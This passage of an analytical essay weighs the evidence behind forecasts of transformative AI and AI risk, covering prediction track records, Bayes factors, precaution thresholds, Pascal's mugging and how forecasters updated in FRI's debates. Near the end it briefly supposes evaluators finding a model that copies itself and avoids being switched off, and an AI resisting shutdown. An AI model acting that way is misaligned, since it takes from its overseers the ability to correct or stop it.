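The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that it came from an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The collection also shrank to 65 predictions after corrections, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, though the median date stayed at 2030.

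The remaining predictions are not very diverse. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only five dated from before 1971. A recent prediction can have failed already only if it gave an early date, so the failures we can count so far will have shorter timelines than the predictions as a whole.

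Later forecasters may have learned something from the first generation. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that public predictions made before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones. But predictions from before and after 2000 look fairly similar, which counts against the newer ones if the older methods were poor.

### How large a discount?

A bad track record makes a warning less informative, but doesn't turn it into evidence of safety. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner learns little from hearing it, but she shouldn't conclude that a fire is less likely.

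We can make a crude estimate of how strongly expert excitement supports the claim that TAI is near. In the 50 years after 1956, experts were wrongly excited for about 17, or a third of the time. If they would almost certainly be excited when TAI was close, their excitement is about three times as likely if TAI is near as if it isn't.

Davidson's simplest model gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. A forecaster who starts there and treats expert excitement as evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 would reach 35%. With a factor of 3, she would reach only 7%. The discount is large but rough, because the 17 years were really a single episode.

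However, the discount can't lower her estimate below the 2.6% prior, which already includes seventy years of failure. Going lower because "AI has failed before" would count those failures twice. The discount also applies only to what people say. Test results and sales need their own assessment, and a forecaster who relied on them has less to discount.

Commercial interest works the same way. Dengel's *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* criticizes a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that we are now in the singularity, a period of runaway technological change. If a company would make such a claim whether or not it was true, the Bayes factor is 1, and we should ignore the claim rather than treat it as evidence of the opposite.

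Karnofsky also concludes that expectations for AI were probably too high from 1956 to 1973, but that this doesn't justify a "massive" burden of proof today. To judge more exactly how much to discount current forecasts, we would need a record of how often long-range forecasts come true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such a record and found that many old forecasts were too vague to score.

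AI sceptics have a mixed record. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the time. Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct, though researchers at the time hardly answered them. More recently, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admitted misjudging people who staked their careers on AI and named several who became influential in the field. But those are the successes, and a fair count would include everyone who made a similar bet on another technology.

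### What believers would have to show

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society face a high "argumentative burden". To justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, they say, someone must show three things:

- Non-biological intelligence is possible, and we could recognise it.
- The way history unfolds stays much the same over long periods.
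- Technology will keep progressing exponentially.

In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams saw that coal output kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. He wrongly predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

But the list is too demanding. TAI is defined by its effects, so a forecaster doesn't have to settle whether a machine that does most human work is truly intelligent. Progress also doesn't have to stay exponential for ever. It only has to continue long enough, and a slower trend could reach TAI later. Fisher and Severini's case is strongest against people who call transformation inevitable, since they would have to be certain of every item on the list, while someone who gives TAI a 20% chance can be much less sure.

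Sceptics also extrapolate. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks technologies follow S-shaped curves, fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Use in the United States has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini point out that such curves assume a limit, when the two sides disagree about whether one exists.

They also want a high standard because belief in AGI could be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies think AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. This is a reason to be careful about acting on the belief or spreading it, but it doesn't make the belief less likely to be true.

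### A lower bar for acting

The philosopher Huw Price also sets his standard by the consequences of being wrong, but he wants a low bar for taking AI risk seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. A criminal court requires strong proof, and so lets some guilty people go, to avoid convicting the innocent.

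The simplest version of the rule is:

*take a precaution if probability of the event × loss the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution*

*threshold probability = cost ÷ avoidable loss*

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay its launch because of freezing weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Suppose, using made-up amounts, that a delay would have cost $10 million, that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a $5 billion loss, and that waiting would have halved the risk. At the engineers' figure, waiting avoids an expected loss of $25 million, which is more than the delay costs. At the managers' figure, it avoids only $25,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 250, so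 an official who was 99% sure the launch would be safe should still have waited.

The same rule shows how far apart the standards for believing and acting can be. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion preparing for TAI by 2036, and would waste the money if TAI didn't come. If it starts from a probability of 2.6%, it needs this much evidence:

| Loss avoided if TAI comes | Probability needed to act | Bayes factor needed to act |
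|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | 37 |
| $200 billion | 5% | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | none |

Believing that TAI by 2036 is more likely than not would require a factor of 37 in every row, so someone can reject that forecast and still support the spending.

Price goes further and puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. For AI that could threaten the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is 38,000 times that limit. So by Price's standard, even most of the sceptics in that tournament gave estimates far too high to ignore.

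The limit is hard to apply, though, because nobody could show that a powerful new technology is that safe. Even under this rule, having enough evidence to take a danger seriously doesn't justify every measure against it. Testing models before release is a small burden compared with the possible loss, but halting AI development could delay medical treatments that would save many lives.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

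Applying the rule requires a probability, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no well-tested theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes people a better justification than that when it restricts what they may do.

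"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but will spread over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it. On this view, anyone who claims that AI will break the pattern has to show why. An obvious reply is that treating AI as a normal technology is itself a choice of reference class. People had to work out how to use earlier inventions, and the dispute is partly about whether AI will do some of that work itself.

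Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also objects that a single probability mixes up evidence and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. We have evidence of a star on one face in six, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. We can rule out only two faces, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give one number might say 1/3, the share of visible faces that have a star.

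He applies this to the concerned group in FRI's 2023 debates, whose median forecast of catastrophe was 25%. That could mean 25% certainty that catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it won't. It could also mean 0.1% certainty that it will and 0.3% certainty that it won't, with the other 99.6% being ignorance. The ratio of evidence for and against is the same in both cases, but a policymaker would want to know which one the forecaster meant.

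Asking the question is sensible and takes little effort, but the answer doesn't settle what to do. With a threshold of 5%, a Belief of 0.1% is too low to justify a precaution, while a Plausibility of 99.7% is more than enough. The policymaker still has to decide how to treat the ignorance, because doing nothing has the same effect as deciding that the probability is below the threshold. Price similarly replies that rough estimates from experts are all we have when we can't avoid a choice.

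Narayanan and Kapoor suggest preferring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is a good answer in many cases. For example, people who put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 2% and people who put it at 50% should both support the spending in the bottom row of the table. Unreliable probabilities are most harmful when a policy is expensive and its value depends on whether the true figure is 1% or 20%. It is reasonable then to place a heavier burden of proof on those who want the policy.

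### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for a small probability, someone can justify almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a trillion trillion times its value. You think there is almost no chance that he is telling the truth, but by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet unless that chance is below one in a trillion trillion. If you assign a smaller probability, he can raise his offer.

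Price replies that the worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people give for disaster are far from tiny. The case for concern also doesn't need an astronomical loss. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, without counting anyone in the far future. This reply works for people who accept estimates of that size, but not for those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust the estimates. FRI's test gives some reason for distrust, since the public's median estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the question came with a list of rare events.

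Another answer is that the probability that the stranger can pay should fall as the promise grows. Anyone can promise a larger amount, so a larger promise is no sign that the stranger can pay it. This keeps muggers from winning by exaggerating, though there is no agreed rule for how fast the probability should fall.

Very small probabilities also tend to come in opposing pairs. A restriction on AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, but it may have an equal chance of dooming us by delaying a technology we turn out to need. Without evidence that one chance is larger, neither is a reason to act.

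The mugging can still arise in a less obvious form, because the rule depends on how much loss a precaution would avoid. Someone might accept a 3% chance of extinction from AI but think that a particular research grant would lower it by only one part in a billion. An advocate who justifies the grant by the size of the future is then relying on a tiny probability. Price's reply addresses only the chance of disaster, so advocates of a specific measure still have to show that it would help.

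### Has the burden shifted to the sceptics?

In 2025 and 2026, some writers argued that the burden of proof had shifted to the sceptics. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman compares doubt about AI on the political left with climate denial. The comparison makes AI forecasting look better grounded than it is, because climate scientists have a natural quantity to measure, temperature, and a well-tested theory of what raises it.

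Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, makes the best case for the shift, though he concedes that AI progress has no such natural measure. He accepts that, for people who distrust long theoretical arguments and want solid trends, caution favoured late dates for human-level AI until perhaps five or ten years ago. Ajeya Cotra's model, for example, depended on a doubtful comparison between computers and brains. Forecasters can now look at what AI systems do and what customers pay for them. He thinks revenue is the better evidence, since people who use AI every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so he puts the burden of proof on those who expect such a slowdown.

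Some arithmetic supports him. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. The table shows how long it would take to reach a tenth of today's world output, or about $11 trillion:

| Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 380% (the 2025 rate) | 4 |
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 25% | 26 |

Even if growth fell to 50% a year, AI would still reach that size by about 2040. The think tank CFG makes a related point in *Beyond the AI Hype*, which accepts that the industry looks like a bubble in some ways but says that proven abilities and real revenue set it apart from earlier bubbles.

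The best reply is that we should trust a trend only as far as we can explain why it will continue. Any successful young company would take over the world economy if we extended its growth far enough, but we know that markets fill up. The dispute is about where AI revenue will level off, and past growth can't settle that. If AI remains a tool for certain kinds of work, revenue could stop well short of $11 trillion. A sceptic can also point out that researchers in the 1960s had real successes to extrapolate from. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* on the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that because a simple program works, the same approach must eventually produce a truly intelligent machine.

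Schubert admits that expert surveys contradict his view, since economists expect only modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly. He gives the surveys less weight because he doubts the respondents have thought much about AI. His doubt is reasonable, but he can't simply assume it is correct, because many of the economists in the 2026 survey worked on the economics of AI.

Schubert has a good case against anyone who still dismisses early dates as armchair speculation. A sceptic now has to name something that will stop AI from spreading through the economy, such as unreliability on long and messy tasks, and say roughly when it will start to slow sales. But even if a sceptic can't do this, that wouldn't establish a date for TAI, because sales could still level off for a reason neither side has thought of.

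## Why months of argument moved forecasters so little

Several studies recorded people's views on AI before and after they received arguments or news. The last column of the table shows the factor by which each group's odds changed, which is the Bayes factor that would justify the same change in a single rational forecaster. The figures are medians, except those for the Harvard audience, which are means.

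| What people received | Who answered | What they forecast | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months of written argument, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.76 |
| Four months of written argument, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Eight weeks of debate, 2023 | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
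| Eight weeks of debate, 2023 | Concerned | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| An hour's talk and discussion, 2026 | Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment by AI, no deadline | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Results of a laboratory trial | Superforecasters and biology experts | A large outbreak caused by people in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Nearly four years of AI progress, 2022 to 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 40% | 2.6 |

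The largest rise in the table followed years of visible progress, not argument. But that row is also the only one about when AI will arrive, and the 2026 superforecasters were different people answering a differently worded question. So the table can't show that observation persuades people better than argument does on the same claim.

The tournament superforecasters' response to Minerva's MATH record is a closer comparison, because the same group barely changed its forecasts of extinction. But a new record is direct evidence about next year's scores and only very indirect evidence about extinction.

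### Was it rational to move so little?

In the 2023 debate, the sceptics' median changed as if they had seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's median changed as if the factor had been 0.75. Raising the sceptics from their final 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would have taken a factor of about 208. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two groups began with different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. The sceptics had also spent the previous summer in a tournament where people made many of the same arguments, so hearing those again should not have moved them further.

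The gap was smaller for less extreme outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. To close that gap, the sceptic's odds would have to rise by a factor of 47. One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of such a disaster as to a 25% chance, and someone who believes that has little reason to work out which figure is right.

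The rule that limited Carlsmith's update, that a rational forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction, also limits sceptics more than concerned participants. A sceptic at 0.12% can think there is at most a 0.6% chance that she will ever reach 20%, because a 0.6% chance of reaching 20% already accounts for her entire 0.12%. A concerned participant at 20% can consistently think there is an 80% chance that she will come down to 0.12%, as long as she would become almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. The more worried group moved more in both 2022 and 2023, but that doesn't show that its members were more open-minded.

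Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the same principle into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right forecast was. It compares two quantities:

*movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²*

*uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)*

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her forecast, and uncertainty is the probability she gives an event times the probability she gives to its not happening. Suppose she is forecasting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. These cases are equally likely,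 so her expected movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty removed by the two tosses.

By this test, people move too much if they overreact to news or forget what they knew before it, and too little if they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, in the tournament that gave superforecasters their name. On average, the volunteers moved 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half.

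Forecasters in general, then, are not especially stubborn. But people forecasting geopolitical questions get regular news and soon learn the answers, so they may behave differently when forecasting the year 2100.

We can't tell from this test whether the AI forecasters moved too little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, a movement of 0.0025, while uncertainty fell by 0.0275, or 11 times as much. A rational forecaster's movement and fall in uncertainty have to match only on average, over everything that might have happened, so this gap doesn't establish underreaction. Suppose a forecaster at 25% had an 80% chance of hearing mildly good news that would take her to 20%, and a 20% chance of hearing bad news that would take her to 45%. The good news would produce the figures above, while the bad news would produce a movement of 0.04 and raise her uncertainty by 0.06. Weighted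 by their chances, the movement and the fall in uncertainty both come to 0.01, so she is rational whichever news she hears.

Augenblick and Rabin show that small changes in one person's forecasts can never prove her irrational. They recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. One concerned participant's fall from 60% to 30% adds 0.09 to that total. Group medians are even less suitable for this test, because a median isn't any one person's forecast and can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Participants also followed the same news, so their changes were not independent.

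The strength of the evidence may matter too. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same and the arguments they heard were weak evidence, they may have changed their forecasts too much, even though the changes were small.

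### Should disagreement itself have moved them?

Even a participant who learned no new facts about AI learned that informed people disagreed with her, which is also evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. Suppose two people start with the same prior and then see different evidence. If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

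For example, suppose Ann and Ben both start at 20%. Ann sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 and rises to 50%. Ben sees separate evidence with a factor of 1/4 and falls to about 6%. When they compare numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, even if neither describes it. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 20%.

This works only because Ann knows that Ben started with the same prior as she did. If he had started at 6% and seen no evidence, his number would give her no reason to move. FRI's participants disputed which side was making the extraordinary claim, which showed that they did not share a prior.

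Aumann's theorem also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning, and FRI's participants mostly didn't. Of the nine sceptics who answered a question about prominent alignment researchers, seven said they would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers halved their estimates of the danger. One explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he might have no reason to change his views when they changed theirs. The concerned participants, in turn, distrusted superforecasters. As a share of the value of consulting a perfect oracle, learning whether superforecasters had become much more worried was worth less than half as much to the median concerned participant as to the median sceptic.

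The theorem doesn't show that anyone in the debate reasoned badly, because it leaves open whether participants were entitled to their different priors. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that rational people can keep different priors only if they disagree about how those priors arose, for example because each thinks her own came from a more reliable process. The sceptics could cite their forecasting records, and the concerned could cite their knowledge of AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, so neither credential is clearly better evidence of a reliable process.

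The philosopher Adam Elga defends a simpler rule for such cases, called the equal-weight view. If someone is as well informed and careful as you are, you should give their opinion the same weight as your own. David Christensen, another philosopher, gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One calculates $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should remain confident in her own answer.

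The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. To reach it, the sceptics would have to multiply their odds by 93, while the concerned would have to divide theirs by only 2.2. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 1.7%, which both sides would reach by changing their odds by the same factor (14). Both methods give the two sides equal weight, but the first answer is about six times the second.

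Who counts as a peer also matters. FRI deliberately recruited 11 people from each side. If it had recruited 20 sceptics and two concerned participants with the same typical views, the simple average would have been about 2% instead of 10%. Splitting the difference between the two groups makes little sense because the organisers chose how many people were in each.

Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that the equal-weight view ignores who has reasoned well. If Ann has weighed the evidence correctly and Ben has made a mistake, the evidence still supports Ann's answer. This is true, but it helps Ann only if she can tell that the mistake is Ben's. Elga accepts that in disputes tied up with many others, people often won't consider each other peers. The AI debate is a dispute of this kind. A sceptic who thinks her opponents are wrong about reference classes, theoretical arguments and how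 society will respond has no obvious reason to rate their judgement as highly as her own. But anyone can dismiss an opponent in this way if they disagree about enough things.

People have deferred only a little to the other side. Carlsmith deferred slightly after the superforecasters reviewed his report, and Scott Alexander did the same after reading about the tournament.

### Looking for confirmation

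Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence rationally, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The risk of embarrassment normally keeps this habit in check. A forecaster with an extreme view of next year will soon look foolish if she is wrong. But few people will be around to check her forecast for 2100, so she can keep collecting reasons to believe it.

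The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, as we would expect if the prospect of being scored restrained them. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. Someone who mostly looks for support for her opinion will tend to find it, and may conclude that her opinion is more common than it is.

Neither finding is decisive. Someone who believes that AI will be harmless until it becomes far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People also commonly overestimate how many others agree with them, even on subjects where feedback is plentiful. Both findings are about the participants most worried about AI, but the superforecasters didn't move towards the other side either. A direct test would randomly assign some forecasters to receive frequent feedback on related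 short-range questions, then check whether their long-range forecasts became more responsive to evidence.

Apparent confirmation bias can be partly rational. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on a US intelligence programme about cognitive bias, lists differing priors among the main causes of confirmation bias, along with motivated reasoning, discounting of evidence and a preference for beliefs that fit together.

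Suppose a sceptic and a worried person both think there is a 50% chance that a certain expert is reliable. A reliable expert is always right, while an unreliable one warns of danger half the time, whatever the truth. The expert now warns that AI is dangerous. If the sceptic previously put the chance of danger at 1% and the worried person put it at 50%, they should now raise their estimates to about 3% and 75%. Both updates multiply the odds by three, so both people give the warning the same weight.

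But they should now disagree about how reliable the expert is. The worried person should still think there is a 50% chance that he is reliable, while the sceptic should lower her estimate to 2%, because a warning she finds so improbable is far more likely to come from an unreliable expert than a reliable one. If he then speaks on another subject, she will pay him almost no attention, which an observer could easily mistake for closed-mindedness.

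Having an extreme view doesn't by itself make someone much less responsive to evidence, at least in politics. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 Americans in total. People with more extreme political views tended to change their beliefs less when they received evidence, but the effect was very small. The studies tested beliefs about questions such as which party's presidents do better for the economy, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forecasts.

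### How far to trust a chain of reasoning

Perhaps both sides understood the arguments but disagreed about how much weight such arguments deserve. In the 2023 debate, three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was over the long chain of events that extinction would require. Another said that theories usually turn out wrong in practice unless they are well grounded in something like mathematics. Sceptics accepted that an AI might seek power or resources whatever its goal, but thought the theoretical case showed only that this was possible, not likely.

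The disagreement is about how often clever people can build a convincing argument for a false conclusion, which is the denominator of the Bayes factor. Suppose two forecasters read the same essay and understand it equally well. Both start at 1%, and both think advocates would find a convincing argument 80% of the time if the conclusion were true. One thinks advocates would also find one 40% of the time if it were false, so her factor is 2 and she moves to 2%. The other thinks they would find one only 4% of the time if it were false, so his factor is 20 and he moves to 17%.

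The figures are invented, but they show how a difference in trust could produce much of the gap between the groups even if their priors were the same. That difference would also explain why the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but not catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics thought existing technology already made such AI very likely. They could base that forecast on systems they had seen, while the case for catastrophe depended on how future systems would behave.

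Sceptics also need some theory, though, because they have to choose a reference class. That choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, as Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The choice is one step instead of six, but nobody has tested it, and the final estimate may depend on it entirely.

We mostly know about this difference from what participants wrote, and people don't always know why they believe things. A sceptic who finds a conclusion absurd may say that she distrusts long arguments when she distrusts only this one. A fairer test would be to give both groups multi-step arguments on an unrelated subject, where the answer is known but obscure, and check whether the sceptics still gave them less weight.

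### What forecasters should do as evidence arrives

These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true, but they predict different reactions to new evidence:

- If forecasters moved little because they had seen little new evidence, they should move a lot when something happens that they thought would be much likelier if they were wrong.
- If distrust of the other side kept them apart, people should follow those they already trust. Superforecasters would tend to move together, as would AI safety researchers, and the gap between the groups could persist.
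- If they were looking for confirmation, forecasts that will soon be scored should follow the evidence, while forecasts for 2100 stay where they are.
- If sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments, better essays should hardly affect them, but dangerous behaviour in real systems should.

So far, superforecasters have responded to events. Their estimates of AI's importance rose on FRI's expert panel, which is evidence that they aren't simply stubborn. The rise is consistent with their trusting observation more than theory, but they may also have been following the experts, whose earlier answers they could see.

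The panel's result doesn't refute the confirmation account either, because the question was about AI's importance by 2040, not extinction by 2100. The few tournament forecasters whom FRI recontacted after GPT-4 mostly kept their views, but a larger group would have to forecast extinction again to show whether long-range views respond to evidence.

The two sides can react to the same event in opposite ways without either being biased. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried if evaluators found that a model could copy itself and avoid being switched off, because the discovery would show that the tests worked and might lead to regulation. Others would be more worried. People may also interpret a vague question differently. If asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident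 that only technically counts. Both could be right about the case they have in mind.

If Augenblick and colleagues are right that people underreact to strong evidence, even forecasters who want to see real demonstrations may react too weakly when they get them. FRI's biosecurity surveys may contain an example. Forecasts of an epidemic were no higher after AI had matched the virologists, though different people answered the second survey.
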